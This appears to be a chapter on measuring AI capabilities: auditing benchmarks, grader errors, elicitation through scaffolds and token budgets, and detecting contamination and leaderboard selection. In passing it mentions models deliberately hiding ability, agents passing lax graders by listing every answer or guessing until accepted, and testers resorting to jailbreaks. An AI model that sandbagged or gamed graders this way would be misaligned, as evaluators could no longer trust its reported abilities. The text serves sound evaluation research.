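Auditors usually start with the tasks that models fail, because unfair rejections show up there. If they stop there, the corrected score can be too high. Suppose a model passes 60 of 100 tasks. Auditors examine the 40 failures, find 15 faulty tasks and drop them, so the score becomes 60/85, or 71%. If they had also examined the passes, they might have found ten where a weak test had accepted wrong work. Dropping those too would give 50/75, or 67%.

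This problem affects part of *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent audit of physics benchmarks. Physicists at Yale and elsewhere examined 308 cases in which a model seemed to have failed. They attributed 194 to faulty questions or answer keys, 95 to graders and 19 to the model. On the physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-written academic questions, GPT-5.6 Sol's average score rose from 47.3% to 78.7% after the team removed 86 of the 202 questions.

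For those questions and three of the other benchmarks, the team examined only questions that Sol had failed on every attempt in an earlier run, so questions with a fault that helped Sol would have stayed in. This could also favour Sol over its rivals, because the team did not look for questions that the rivals had failed unfairly. Sol's lead over Anthropic's Fable 5 on the Humanity's Last Exam questions grew from 0.3 points to 3.0.

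Selection can't explain the whole increase, though. On CMT-Benchmark, a set of 50 problems about the theory of solids and liquids, the physicists examined every question and kept 49, repairing many of them. Sol's score still rose from 61.0% to 87.2%.

Auditors can reduce the bias by also examining a random sample of passes. When Buchanan and colleagues applied their agent-based audit to 34 tasks from the Harbor-Index collection, it flagged 14. The collection's maintainers read all 34 and confirmed 12 of the flags, but also found faults that the agents had missed, including a wrong reference answer.

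### Choosing a grader

| Grader | Cost | Correct work it may reject | Wrong work it may accept |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exact match with an answer key | Almost nothing | A correct answer in another form | A lucky guess |
| Hidden program tests | Cheap to run, expensive to write well | A valid design the tests didn't anticipate | A program whose faults the tests never trigger |
| Model judge with a rubric | A model call or more per answer | An unfamiliar but valid approach | A fluent answer with an error in it |
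| Expert judgement | Minutes to days of a specialist's time | An approach the expert misunderstands | A subtle error that the expert overlooks |

Exact matching works well when the answer has only one reasonable form, as with a multiple-choice letter, but it can reject a correct answer written in another form. In one of Ansari and colleagues' physics problems, Sol gave the tension in a rope as P/(3√6) and got zero because the answer key had the same quantity written as (√6/18)P. The software that finds the answer in the model's text can fail too. *Auditing the Audit* (2026) describes a program that could read only 44% of one model's answers to TruthfulQA and marked the rest wrong. Some graders look for the correct answer anywhere in the reply, which solves part of this problem but lets an agent pass by listing every possible answer.

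Program tests suit tasks where the result has to work but many designs are acceptable. Zhu and colleagues advise measuring how much of the code the tests exercise. They also recommend safeguards against random passes and failures in tests that simulate a user's whole workflow. For tasks that change a database or a website, the grader should check that the agent made the right change and left everything else alone.

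Some work has no single correct form. If Double Payment also required a letter to the supplier, the designers could write a rubric listing points such as "names both payment dates" and "asks for the right amount", and have a model judge each one. In Ansari and colleagues' audit, graders that relied on fixed rules accounted for 88 of the 130 apparent failures on two benchmarks. On a third, where a model helped with the grading, the grading accounted for three of 22. This comparison is rough because the questions differed. A model judge can also make mistakes that a simple rule would avoid. The judge in WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on websites, accepted an empty reply to questions whose correct answer is "N/A".

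Before relying on a model judge, the designers should have experts grade a sample of the same answers without seeing its verdicts. The percentage of matching verdicts can be misleading. If 90 of 100 answers are correct, a judge that accepts everything agrees with the experts 90% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of verdicts that match, and pₑ is the share that would match by chance, given how often each side marks an answer correct. For the judge that accepts everything, both are 0.9, so κ is 0, whereas complete agreement gives a κ of 1.

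Buchanan and colleagues used kappa to compare models that looked for faulty tasks in Terminal-Bench. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini agreed on 69 of the 89 tasks, or 78%, but chance alone would produce about 50% agreement, so κ was 0.55. Two stronger coding agents reached a κ of 0.80 on the harder question of which kind of fault each task had. Two judges can agree and both be wrong, so designers also need to compare their judgments with people's. Buchanan and colleagues' audit process flagged 71.4% of the tasks that needed repair, and 57.1% of the tasks it flagged were repaired in the new version. That is accurate enough for deciding which tasks people should look at first, but not for repairing tasks without them.

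Kappa also hides the direction of the errors. Let t be the share of answers that are truly correct, r the share of correct answers that the grader rejects, and a the share of wrong answers that it accepts. Then

score = t(1 − r) + (1 − t)a

Suppose a grader rejects 5% of correct answers and never accepts a wrong one. A model that is right 40% of the time scores 38%, and grading errors account for only 3% of its apparent failures. A model that is right 98% of the time scores 93.1%, and grading errors account for 71% of its apparent failures. A grader that was good enough for weak models can therefore be useless for finding what the best models still can't do.

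### When the model is right and the answer key is wrong

Answer keys written by leading specialists contain errors too. For *TheoPhysEval*, Ramesh Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) asked specialists in theoretical physics for research problems with unpublished solutions that were easy to check but hard to guess. Some contributors took problems from their private notes. More often, contributors changed something in a calculation they had recently published, such as the number of dimensions of space, so that nobody could look up or guess the new answer. The team kept problems that models could solve because it wanted the 50 problems to represent ordinary research calculations.

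Many of the answers were formulas, which physicists can write in many equivalent ways. The researchers considered having a model judge decide whether two formulas matched, but thought it would add errors. Instead, they gave the agents values for the quantities in the problem, sometimes including irrelevant ones, and asked for a number. For example, they rewrote a question about how fast hypothetical particles called axions turn into light so that it asked for the rate at each of two particle masses.

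OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with web access, solved 49 of the 50 problems at an average cost of under $3 each. The researchers initially marked several more of its answers wrong, but when they checked with the contributors, they found subtle errors in the contributors' own solutions. In each case, the corrected solution matched Astra's answer. The researchers also found two prompts that didn't specify a convention, and changed the answer key to accept the agents' choices.

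These corrections started from apparent failures, so they could have raised the score unfairly. The risk is smaller here than with weak program tests, because an agent is unlikely to match a specialist's long number by accident. They could still agree on a wrong answer if both used the same misprinted formula. Each agent attempted the full set only once with web access, so a second run might give a slightly different score.

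A second specialist could have solved each problem before any model saw it, but few people can, and some problems would take them days. An easier precaution is to give the problems to several strong models from different companies and recheck the answer key wherever the models agree on a different answer.

### Comparing models with people

A score of 60% on Double Payment is easier to interpret if we know how accountants score on it. To collect a human baseline, the designers recruit people with stated qualifications and let them practise with the software. The recruits then get the same instructions, files and time as the model, and the same grader scores their work. Ideally, whoever checks the work doesn't know whether a person or a model did it.

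A human baseline depends on the time limit. If nine of 20 accountants have a correct list after half an hour and 16 have one after two hours, the baseline is 45% at the shorter limit and 80% at the longer one. A model that scores 60% beats the first baseline but not the second. Tools can matter as much. An accountant who can sort the spreadsheet will find repeated invoice numbers in minutes, while one with a printed copy might miss several. Pay affects effort. A fixed fee per task rewards people for finishing quickly, whereas a bonus for correct answers gives them a reason to check their work.

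Choosing people for a human comparison is hardest when the tasks are specialised. Ramesh Chandra and colleagues doubt that any physicist could attempt more than a fraction of their 50 problems, so the average physicist would score very low on the full set. If the leading specialist in each area attempted only the problems in that area, the human score could be close to 100%. The researchers didn't test this, but they estimate that a typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less, and experts in neighbouring fields considerably longer. For one problem, a physicist took about a day to adapt a calculation from an earlier paper he had co-written. The team thinks other experts, working without AI, would have needed several days.

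Published baselines seldom include enough detail to show which comparison the designers made. *HumanVQA* (2026) examined reports on 101 benchmarks for models that process images and text. Of these, 49 had a human baseline, and only one of those stated a time limit. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological abilities, asks developers to state how many people took part, what qualifications they had, how they were recruited and what resources they could use. It also asks for any differences between the human test and the model's. Developers without a human baseline should explain why one would be inappropriate or impractical, and offer another point of comparison, such as expert judgement or earlier models' scores.

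## How do evaluators bring out the best a model can do?

A model can fail a task because it misread the prompt, ran out of tokens or refused. A low score is therefore evidence that the model lacks an ability only if elicitation, the work of drawing out what the model can do, was adequate. *Declare and Justify* (2024), an argument about how to regulate AI, lists adequate elicitation among the core assumptions behind safety tests and concludes that developers can't yet justify many of those assumptions well.

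Testers can bring out more of a model's ability in several ways, from rewording a prompt, which takes almost no effort, to training the model further. Each method can also produce a misleading score.

### Prompts and scaffolds

A clearer prompt can fix some failures. An agent may describe how to do a task instead of doing it, wait for approval that nobody will give, or not know today's date. METR (2024), in its example guidelines for elicitation, calls such failures spurious because a small fix removes them on almost any task. Rewording the prompt becomes misleading when it adds hints that help only with the test questions. METR therefore lets testers explain how the tools work, but counts it as a real failure if the model lacks a fact that only one task requires.

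Tools correct a different kind of failure. For example, a model that can run code doesn't have to do long calculations in text. Testers disagree about how much a more elaborate scaffold adds. Sceptics suspected that METR's general-purpose scaffolds understated models' time horizons, because Anthropic and OpenAI have put a lot of work into scaffolds for their own models. A model's time horizon is the length of tasks, measured by how long they take humans, that it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%.

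METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) tested this suspicion. METR ran Opus 4.5 in the simple ReAct loop and in Claude Code. It ran GPT-5 in OpenAI's scaffold, Codex, and in METR's own scaffold, Triframe. In Triframe, copies of the model propose several actions before each step and other copies rate them. METR then repeatedly resampled the results at random and counted how often each scaffold did better. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant.

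A token shortage probably doesn't explain the result, since quadrupling Opus 4.5's budget in Claude Code to 32 million tokens barely changed its time horizon. The transcripts suggest another reason, as GPT-5 in Codex often finished by offering to do more work when there was no user to reply. METR points out that people mostly use these scaffolds interactively. METR also had to rescore some runs because the grader had rejected correct answers containing stray spaces or line breaks. The comparison covers only two models, and METR thinks small changes to the prompts could moderately improve both company scaffolds.

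A bad scaffold can hide a model's ability. In an older experiment with GPT-4, METR (2024) found that two open-source agents did noticeably worse than its own very simple one. With better tools, better prompts and a system that picked the best of eight proposed actions, the simple agent's success rate then rose from 30% to 38%, but chance could explain the gain. The first priority is therefore a scaffold that works properly. Extra features may add little, and some make scores misleading. For example, a browsing tool with special rules for one website in the test would raise the score without helping the model anywhere else.

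### Reasoning effort and token budget

A larger inference budget corrects for failures in which the model ran out of compute before it could finish the task. The largest study of this effect, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), was led by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). It tested six models, from Opus 4 and GPT-5 to Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, on up to 100 tasks from each of five benchmarks. Every model used the same ReAct scaffold and made ten attempts at each task. When the record of an attempt grew too long, the model replaced the older part with a summary. It could submit up to 999 answers per attempt, and the attempt counted as a success if any answer was right, except on HealthBench, which gives partial credit.

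| Benchmark | Usual budget (upper end), tokens | Budget in the study, tokens | Average gain, points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath, advanced mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench, hard questions | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

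The top two averages are rough because their reported margins are almost as large as the gains, and the FrontierMath set had only 12 problems. The gains on the two coding benchmarks are small partly because the usual token budgets are already large. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that performance on these benchmarks rose by about 25% when the budget went from 1 million to 10 million tokens, so a tester who stopped at 1 million would have missed far more than the table suggests.

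On HealthBench, however, all six models' scores levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens. AISI thinks extra tokens help most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code or trying an attack. McFadyen and colleagues caution that another scaffold might still produce gains on HealthBench.

Token budgets matter particularly for long tasks. AISI found that in hacking and software engineering, the number of tokens an agent needs rises roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would take. According to the fitted curves, a task that takes a person ten times as long needs about five to ten times as many tokens, so a fixed budget cuts off the longest tasks first. One of AISI's exercises, a simulated network attack, would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a budget of less than 30 million tokens.

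The token budget also changes how fast models seem to be improving. AISI measured time horizons on its hacking tasks at an 80% success rate. One recent model's horizon was about 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens per task and about 4 hours with 50 million. Newer models gained more from large budgets than older ones, so the trend across the past year's frontier models was about 60% steeper at the larger budget.

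A high-budget score can also overstate what a user would get. McFadyen and colleagues gave credit for any correct submission, but someone without the answer key wouldn't know which submission to trust. When they counted only the first or the last submission, success rates fell on most benchmarks, and fell most on HealthBench, where models often replaced a good answer with a worse one.

### A threshold crossed by spending more

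Suppose the company behind Juniper, the invented model from the earlier example, also wants to know how well Juniper can hack. The company prepares 40 exercises, allows five attempts at each, and decides in advance to add extra safeguards if the success rate reaches 20%.

| Token budget per attempt | Successes in 200 attempts | Success rate | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 million | 10 | 5% | Below the threshold |
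| 10 million | 35 | 17.5% | Below the threshold |
| 50 million | 60 | 30% | Above the threshold |

The first and last rates come from an illustration in AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a study with the testing company Irregular. The middle row follows the pattern AISI found in its real hacking tests, where each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points. On that pattern, Juniper would cross the threshold at about 14 million tokens. A company that stopped at 10 million would wrongly conclude that Juniper didn't need the safeguards.

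The company could have noticed that the score was still rising. McFadyen and colleagues measure the slope at the end of a test as

g = (y(B) − y(B/2)) / log₁₀ 2

where y(B) is the success rate at budget B, and g is the gain in percentage points for each tenfold increase in budget. They describe the remaining growth as weak if g is below 1. Juniper gains about 5.4 points per doubling, so g is 5.4 / 0.301, or about 18. Even the 30% is therefore a lower limit on what Juniper can do.

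The company can fill in all three rows from one set of runs by counting how many of the 50-million-token attempts had succeeded by 2 million and by 10 million tokens. AISI's runs with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 each on average. At that price, the 200 attempts would cost about $2,000.

Irregular suggests another way to choose a budget, which is to find the one with the lowest total cost per success. This method gives a good estimate of what an attacker would pay per success but is a poor way to measure the most a model can do, because the model may keep solving harder tasks after the cost per success starts to rise. AISI is trying to define "minimum informative budgets" by checking when extra tokens stop helping a model solve harder tasks.

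### Several attempts instead of one

A tester can also divide a token budget among several attempts, which helps when a model commits early to a bad approach. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long attempt with ten attempts that each had a tenth of the tokens. On Humanity's Last Exam, splitting the budget raised the chance of at least one success from 41.7% to 60.6%. On FrontierMath, the chance rose only from 62.5% to 65.3%, and three of the six models did worse with ten short attempts. Newer models generally gained less from splitting the budget.

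Counting the best of ten attempts suits a user who can recognise a success, but a student with a hard chemistry question usually can't tell which of ten answers is right. Feedback from the grader raises the same problem. In half of the attempts, McFadyen and colleagues told the model whether each answer was correct. Allowing the model to resubmit added 25.2 points on Humanity's Last Exam with this feedback and 9.3 points without it. Part of that difference is probably due to models guessing until the grader accepted an answer. A fairer method is to have a model choose among the answers without seeing the answer key. In a small pilot, this recovered much of the lost performance on some benchmarks.

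### Refusals and further training

None of these methods helps if the model won't attempt the task, as in the hacking exercises that one model kept refusing. METR counts refusals as spurious failures because a small amount of training is likely to remove them. Testers can ask the developer for a "helpful-only" version, which hasn't been trained to refuse. *Model evals for dangerous capabilities*, a checklist for AI companies, recommends giving outside testers at least this version, with the product's filters turned off.

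The score of a helpful-only version can also mislead, by overstating what an ordinary user could get from the product. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* calls on companies to report results from tests run both before and after they add protections. If testers use jailbreaks because they have no helpful-only version, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science wants the report to describe the jailbreaks and their effect.

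The most expensive option is fine-tuning, which means training the model further on tasks similar to those in the test. It can correct poor tool use and bad habits that no prompt removes, and it can recover ability that a model deliberately hides. In METR's GPT-4 experiment, OpenAI's further training raised the raw model's score from 5% of the tasks to 30% with the same simple scaffold. METR's own work on the scaffold then added only 8 points. The raw model could probably have scored higher, because METR spent only a day or two on prompts for it.

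Fine-tuning gives misleading results when the training examples are too similar to the test, because the model may memorise solutions or learn a trick that works only on those tasks. Even without memorisation, testing a model trained on thousands of expert examples shows what someone with those examples could get it to do, which may be irrelevant to an attacker who has none.

### A protocol for elicitation

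Testers who try many prompts and keep the best will usually end up with a score that is partly luck. To avoid this, they can tune the setup on one set of tasks and report the result on another. The Network suggests three sets:

- Two to five tasks for trying things out by hand.
- 70–80% of the tasks for tuning prompts, settings and tools.
- 20–30% for the final score, which nobody looks at during tuning.

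The Network calls these shares a rule of thumb. For small benchmarks, they leave few tasks for the final score. With 100 tasks, the final set might have 25. If a model solved 40% of those, the 95% confidence interval would extend about 19 percentage points either way, so the tester might do better to tune on fewer tasks.

During tuning, testers record every setting they try, including those they reject, and read the transcripts of failed attempts. METR sorts the failures into three kinds.

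| Kind of failure | Example | What to do if it appears in the final test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Spurious | The scaffold cuts off part of the instructions | Fix it and rerun the task, or count the attempt as a success |
| Real | The model misunderstands a difficult technical idea | Leave it as a failure |
| Trade-off | The agent checks every step so carefully that it runs out of tokens | Leave it as a failure if the testers tried to fix it during tuning |

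A trade-off is a failure that is easy to fix on one set of tasks, but the fix may hurt performance on another. For example, telling the agent to check less would help on long tasks but could cause mistakes on short ones. Testers may also decide during tuning to treat a particular trade-off as a spurious failure.

Under METR's stopping rule, testers must deal with every spurious failure before they run the final test. They must also address all the major causes of failure, or the five most important if new kinds keep appearing as they fix the old ones. If the model does much better on the tuning tasks than on the final ones, the testers may have fitted the setup too closely to the tuning tasks. Failures on easy tasks suggest that elicitation is still poor.

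At the end, the testers state that they know of no easy way to improve the result dramatically. Ideally, another team then tries to improve it. An outside reviewer can read the final transcripts and check that every remaining failure has an explanation.

METR described its 2024 guidelines as informed guesses and had not yet used them in a full evaluation. The guidelines also bias scores upward, because testers fix failures but leave lucky successes alone. This suits an estimate of a model's upper limit, but it would make a comparison unfair if one model got more fixes than another.

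### How much effort is enough?

According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires developers to use elicitation that is at least state of the art. The elicitation must also match the abilities of people who might misuse the model, and the way the developer expects others to use the model.

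The case for matching a realistic adversary is that testing a model with more effort than any attacker could manage could lead a company to restrict a harmless model. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* notes that attackers differ in elicitation skill, subject knowledge and computing resources. A realistic adversary can still be well resourced. For its security rules, the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) describes a group of about ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million. At AISI's average price, that money would buy roughly 100,000 runs with a 50-million-token limit, compared with the 200 runs in Juniper's test. METR adds that after a wide release, many users will try many approaches, so the developer has to worry about the one that works best.

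A tester who uses the best known method doesn't have to guess about attackers, and an auditor can compare the tester's methods with published research. But the best method changes over time and from model to model, and it isn't always the most elaborate one, as METR found with Codex and Claude Code. A tester may therefore have to try several methods to find it.

Both standards describe what people can do with a model today. A safety margin allows for improvements that come after the test. METR's judgement of GPT-5, for example, covered further incremental development of similar models. When OpenAI released GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR checked whether it was an incremental improvement and concluded that it was.

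Deciding how wide the margin should be is difficult. Eli and Joel, in *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*, measure later improvements by their compute-equivalent gain. If a new tool raises a model's score as much as five times the training compute would, its gain is 5. AISI cites research estimating the gain from elicitation at between 5 and 20. That range is too wide to set a precise margin, and converting it into points on a particular test requires another estimate.

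A margin is also a poor substitute for trying methods that were available to the tester. A margin based on METR's 2024 scaffold work would have been about 8 points, but Juniper's score rose by 25 points with only a larger budget. It makes more sense to measure the effect of known methods and keep the margin for methods nobody has tried. METR (2025) includes both state-of-the-art elicitation and safety margins in a model safety framework based on the EU's code.

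*Declare and Justify* is stricter, arguing that regulation should require developers to halt development if they can't justify their assumptions about elicitation. It also finds that they can't yet justify many of these assumptions, so this rule could stop a great deal of work on models that later turn out to be harmless. A more practical rule would depend on whether the developer can correct a mistake. If people can download a model, the original test needs a wider margin, because the company can't add safeguards to their copies later.

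### Equal treatment or the best treatment

Suppose testers try two models in two scaffolds. In the first, model A leads model B by 10 points, 60% to 50%. In the second, B leads by 4 points, 58% to 54%. Both comparisons treat the models equally, but neither shows the best that both can do. If each model gets its better scaffold, A leads by 2 points, 60% to 58%.

METR's preliminary results suggested that Opus 4.5 does better in the ReAct scaffold and GPT-5 in Triframe, and its main measurements paired them that way. This is a good way to estimate how much each model can do, but a buyer who plans to use one particular scaffold should test both models in it.

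According to the Network, testers should always score every model the same way, but they should use the same prompts and settings only if the purpose of the test requires it, because a prompt that suits one model may reveal little about another. Testers who fit the setup to each model can make the comparison fairer by giving every model the same number of tuning runs. For tracking progress, McFadyen and colleagues recommend comparing models at the same budget, over a wide range of budgets, so that readers can see whether a model's lead depends on the budget.

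In its hacking tests, AISI can't use one token budget both to compare models over time and to measure the most they can do. According to ITPro's *AI is getting better at security*, AISI keeps a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task so that it can compare new models with old ones, although the limit lowers their success rates. Without the limit, the best models would solve so many of the tasks that AISI couldn't calculate their time horizons. AISI has to run separate tests with much larger budgets to find out what the same models could do for a well-funded attacker.

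## How are models kept from being trained to the test?

Testers sometimes train a model on practice tasks to bring out an ability it already has. Developers can also train a model on such tasks before any tester sees it, on purpose or by accident. A high score may then reflect preparation for one test more than the ability the test is meant to measure. The table shows four ways this can happen, using TripLogic, the invented reasoning test with the question about when Rosa came home from her trip.

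| Route | In TripLogic | Error, gaming or learning? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Copies of the test | The training data contain the question about Rosa and its answer | An error, or gaming if the developer did it on purpose |
| Paraphrases and discussions | A forum post works through the same problem with another traveller's name | Often an accident, and sometimes ordinary learning |
| Practice on similar tasks | The developer trains on thousands of other puzzles about holidays | Learning if the skill carries over to other work, gaming if only the score rises |
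| Picking the best of many versions | A company tests 27 versions and publishes only the top score | A sensible way to choose a version, but a misleading way to report its score |

Paraphrases and practice are the hardest to judge, because a model that learned the date of Peru's independence day from a travel website has learned something useful. A practical check is whether the model also improves on other tests of the same ability. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, call an improvement shallow if it extends to unseen questions from the same benchmark but not to related benchmarks. They also discuss the objection that developers now try to cover every common task in training, and a user whose work is among those tasks may not care how well the model does other tasks.

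### Searching the training data

The simplest way to find copies is to compare texts. A common rule flags any training example that shares 13 consecutive words or tokens with a test question. *From Task Affinities to Optimal Allocations* (2026) describes an audit of about 6 million examples that combined this rule with searches for exact matches and similar meanings. The audit flagged 20.77% of a set of hard mathematics problems, but the researchers did not count every match as contamination. Mathematics problems share many stock phrases, so somebody has to read the matches.

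Text comparison also misses a great deal. Spiesberger and colleagues searched the public training data of the language model Olmo 3, including all the data from the later stages of training and a 1% sample of the rest, about 260 gigabytes in total. They used software to find the training examples closest in meaning to each test question, then had language models judge whether learning to solve each example would be enough to solve the question.

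The researchers found at least one such duplicate for 76% of the problems from CodeForces, a programming contest site, and for every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises. They then ran the filters that several developers have published. The best filter removed 6.5% of the CodeForces duplicates. All the filters together removed 10.9% of the CodeForces duplicates and 0.6% of the MBPP duplicates.

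These duplicates don't necessarily mean anyone did something wrong. One MBPP exercise is to write a function that turns a list of lists into a single list, which any decent programming course would cover. But the search also found exact copies of at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles on which Olmo's developers had reported scores. They have since corrected the mistake. Outsiders could find it only because the data were public, and they can't run the same search on most frontier models.

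### Asking the model what it remembers

A tester who can't see a model's training data can still check whether the model recites parts of the test. OpenAI did this for SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, alongside its audit of the benchmark's flawed tests. It used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. For each problem, GPT-5 had the ID, the description, the original fix and the hidden tests, and it could change its approach over 15 turns. A judge model rated how much new information about the problem each reply contained. In the strongest cases, another judge checked that GPT-5 hadn't given the answer away, and people reviewed the examples that OpenAI published.

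In the most striking reply, Gemini 3 Flash produced details of the task description and the exact fix, including line numbers, from the problem's ID alone. GPT-5.2 received a hint that a login function shouldn't query the database when the username is missing. Its fix also checked for a missing password, as the original fix did, although the hint didn't mention passwords. Opus 4.5 quoted word for word a comment from the code that one fix had removed. This is weaker evidence, because the comment was already in a public software library before the fix, so Opus could have learned it there.

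OpenAI concluded that all three models had seen some of the problems and solutions in training. It didn't publish how often each model recalled a solution, so nobody can use the probe to correct the models' scores. The same probe found fewer and milder cases on SWE-Bench Pro, where no model reproduced a complete fix.

A model can also remember useful facts without having seen the test. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a setting called `edit_only`, which the description didn't mention. In its reasoning, the model recalled roughly which version of Django, a toolkit for building websites, introduced the setting. A programmer who reads Django's release notes might know that too.

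A recall probe misses any model that benefited from the answers but can't or won't recite them. Other detectors measure the probability a model assigns to the text of each question, on the theory that it assigns higher probability to text it was trained on. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that most existing detectors did little better than chance on some contaminated reasoning models, so a clean result is weak evidence that a model wasn't trained on the test.

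### Writing the test again

A tester can write new questions of the same kind and look for a drop in the score, without having to determine what a model remembers. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) did this for GSM8K, the set of school mathematics problems, in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. People wrote 2,108 new problems without help from language models. Other people solved each one without seeing the intended answer, and the team discarded any problem on which the two answers differed. After a further check, the team kept 1,205 problems whose answers were about as large as those in GSM8K, and called the set GSM1k.

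A drop in score is weak evidence of training to the test if the new test is harder. To compare GSM1k with the older GSM8K, the team showed people four GSM8K problems and one GSM1k problem, and paid them to find the GSM1k one. People picked correctly 21.8% of the time, when guessing would give 20%. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems or 4.36 GSM1k problems, so GSM1k was probably no harder.

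Some models scored up to 8% lower on the new problems in GSM1k, and most versions of Microsoft's Phi and Mistral's models showed a drop. The frontier models of 2024 showed almost none. Even the affected models could solve problems they had not memorized. Phi-2, for example, dropped by 6% but still solved over half of GSM1k.

To see whether memorisation explained the drops, the team measured how probable each model found the text of GSM8K:

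L = (1/c) × Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

Here p is the probability the model gives to each token after reading the ones before it, and c is the number of characters. Dividing by c makes L comparable between models that split text into different tokens. Models with a higher L tended to have larger drops in score, but the rank correlation was only 0.36. The team suggests that some developers trained on similar problems or used GSM8K to choose which version of a model to release.

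Later work shows that a model's score can be inflated even if it does no worse on unseen questions. Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on reworded versions of half the questions in MuSR, a test of reasoning about long stories. Its accuracy rose from 66% to between 86% and 88% on both that half and the half left out of training. It would probably do as well on newly written MuSR questions, so a comparison like GSM1k would not reveal the inflation.

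A tester needs a different benchmark of the same ability to find this kind of improvement. Olmo's score on TrueDetective, another set of mysteries, stayed at about 28%. Guessing would earn 24%, so this is weak evidence that the model hadn't become better at mysteries in general. In the MBPP experiment, by contrast, practice on reworded exercises also raised the score on another programming test, HumanEval, from 55% to 67%, which looks more like learning to program.

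The researchers also tested a more realistic level of contamination by training three small models on 10,000 examples, 500 of which were reworded MuSR questions, with four versions of each original. After ten passes through the data, the models scored 10 to 11 points higher on unseen MuSR questions than models trained on clean data. However, the researchers based this level on their estimate of the duplicate rate for MBPP, and they had found no MuSR duplicates in Olmo's data. A benchmark of unusual puzzles may be much less exposed to contamination than one of standard exercises.

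### Comparing old and new tasks

If a benchmark records when each task appeared, a tester can compare a model's scores on tasks from before and after the end of its training. Suppose TripLogic adds 200 questions a year. A model with training data up to the end of 2025 scores 70% on the questions from 2025 and 60% on those from 2026. The 95% margin on the difference is

1.96 × √(0.7 × 0.3 / 200 + 0.6 × 0.4 / 200) ≈ 0.09

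so chance alone is an unlikely explanation for the 10-point drop. But the 2026 questions may simply be harder. An older model, trained before either set appeared, can help to settle this. If it also scores 10 points lower on the 2026 questions, they are probably harder. If it does equally well on both sets, contamination becomes more likely.

The comparison fails if the developer trained the model further after the stated date, or if a "new" task reuses an old problem. It also does not detect training on similar tasks, which can raise both scores equally.

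### The best of 27

A company can raise its published score without extra training by submitting several versions of a model and reporting the best. Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard where visitors enter a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. A statistical model turns the votes into ratings, which are partly luck because the number of votes is limited.

Suppose that N versions all have the same true rating R, and that luck shifts each measured rating by a random amount with standard error s. If the shifts follow a bell curve, the best measured rating is on average about

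R + s × Φ⁻¹((N − 0.375) / (N + 0.25))

where Φ⁻¹(q) is how many standard errors above the middle of the curve a score must be to beat a share q of all scores. For N = 27, q is 26.625 / 27.25, or 0.977, and Φ⁻¹(0.977) is 2.0. The best of 27 equally good versions will therefore look about two standard errors better than it is. The best of ten will look about 1.5 standard errors better.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) counted 27 private versions from Meta on Chatbot Arena in the month before it released Llama 4, and ten from Google between January and March 2025. They also submitted two identical copies of one of their own models, which received ratings of 1052 and 1069, each with a margin of about 20 points either way. Four other models ranked between the copies. If those are 95% margins, the standard error was about 11 points, and the best of 27 identical copies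 would gain about 22 points by chance. On the usual scale for such ratings, a 22-point lead means winning about 53% of votes.

Many of the researchers work for Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard. They argue that private testing gave a few large companies an unfair advantage. In their simulations, private testing raised the top rating by much more than 22 points, but their figures are inconsistent. They report a gain of about 100 points for 10 versions in one place and about 50 points for 20 versions in another.

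Arena, which runs the leaderboard, replied that the simulated gain depended on a spread between versions that the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. Arena calculated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which disappears as new visitors vote. This is compatible with the estimate from the identical copies. The formula gives a gain of about 2.2 standard errors for 50 versions, so 11 points corresponds to a standard error of about 5 points, which shrinks as votes accumulate. Arena also denied favouring anyone. It said that its testing policy had been public since March 2024 and that any company could submit as many versions as Arena's system could handle.

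Arena had stressed that it published a score only for the version a company released. Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, objected that this didn't address the main problem, which was that a company could still test dozens of versions, release the one with the highest score and leave the other scores unpublished.

The size of the problem depends on how much the versions really differ. If their true ratings have a standard deviation of t and the measurement error has a standard deviation of s, the top-rated of 27 versions will lead the average version by about 2√(t² + s²). On average, a share t² / (t² + s²) of that lead is real and the rest is luck. If t and s are both 11 points, the lead is about 31 points, and half of it is real. New votes remove the half due to luck. Arena sees the remaining half as a benefit, because a good benchmark should help companies find their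 best model. But it shows only that Arena's visitors prefer that version, which may not be the best one for other work.

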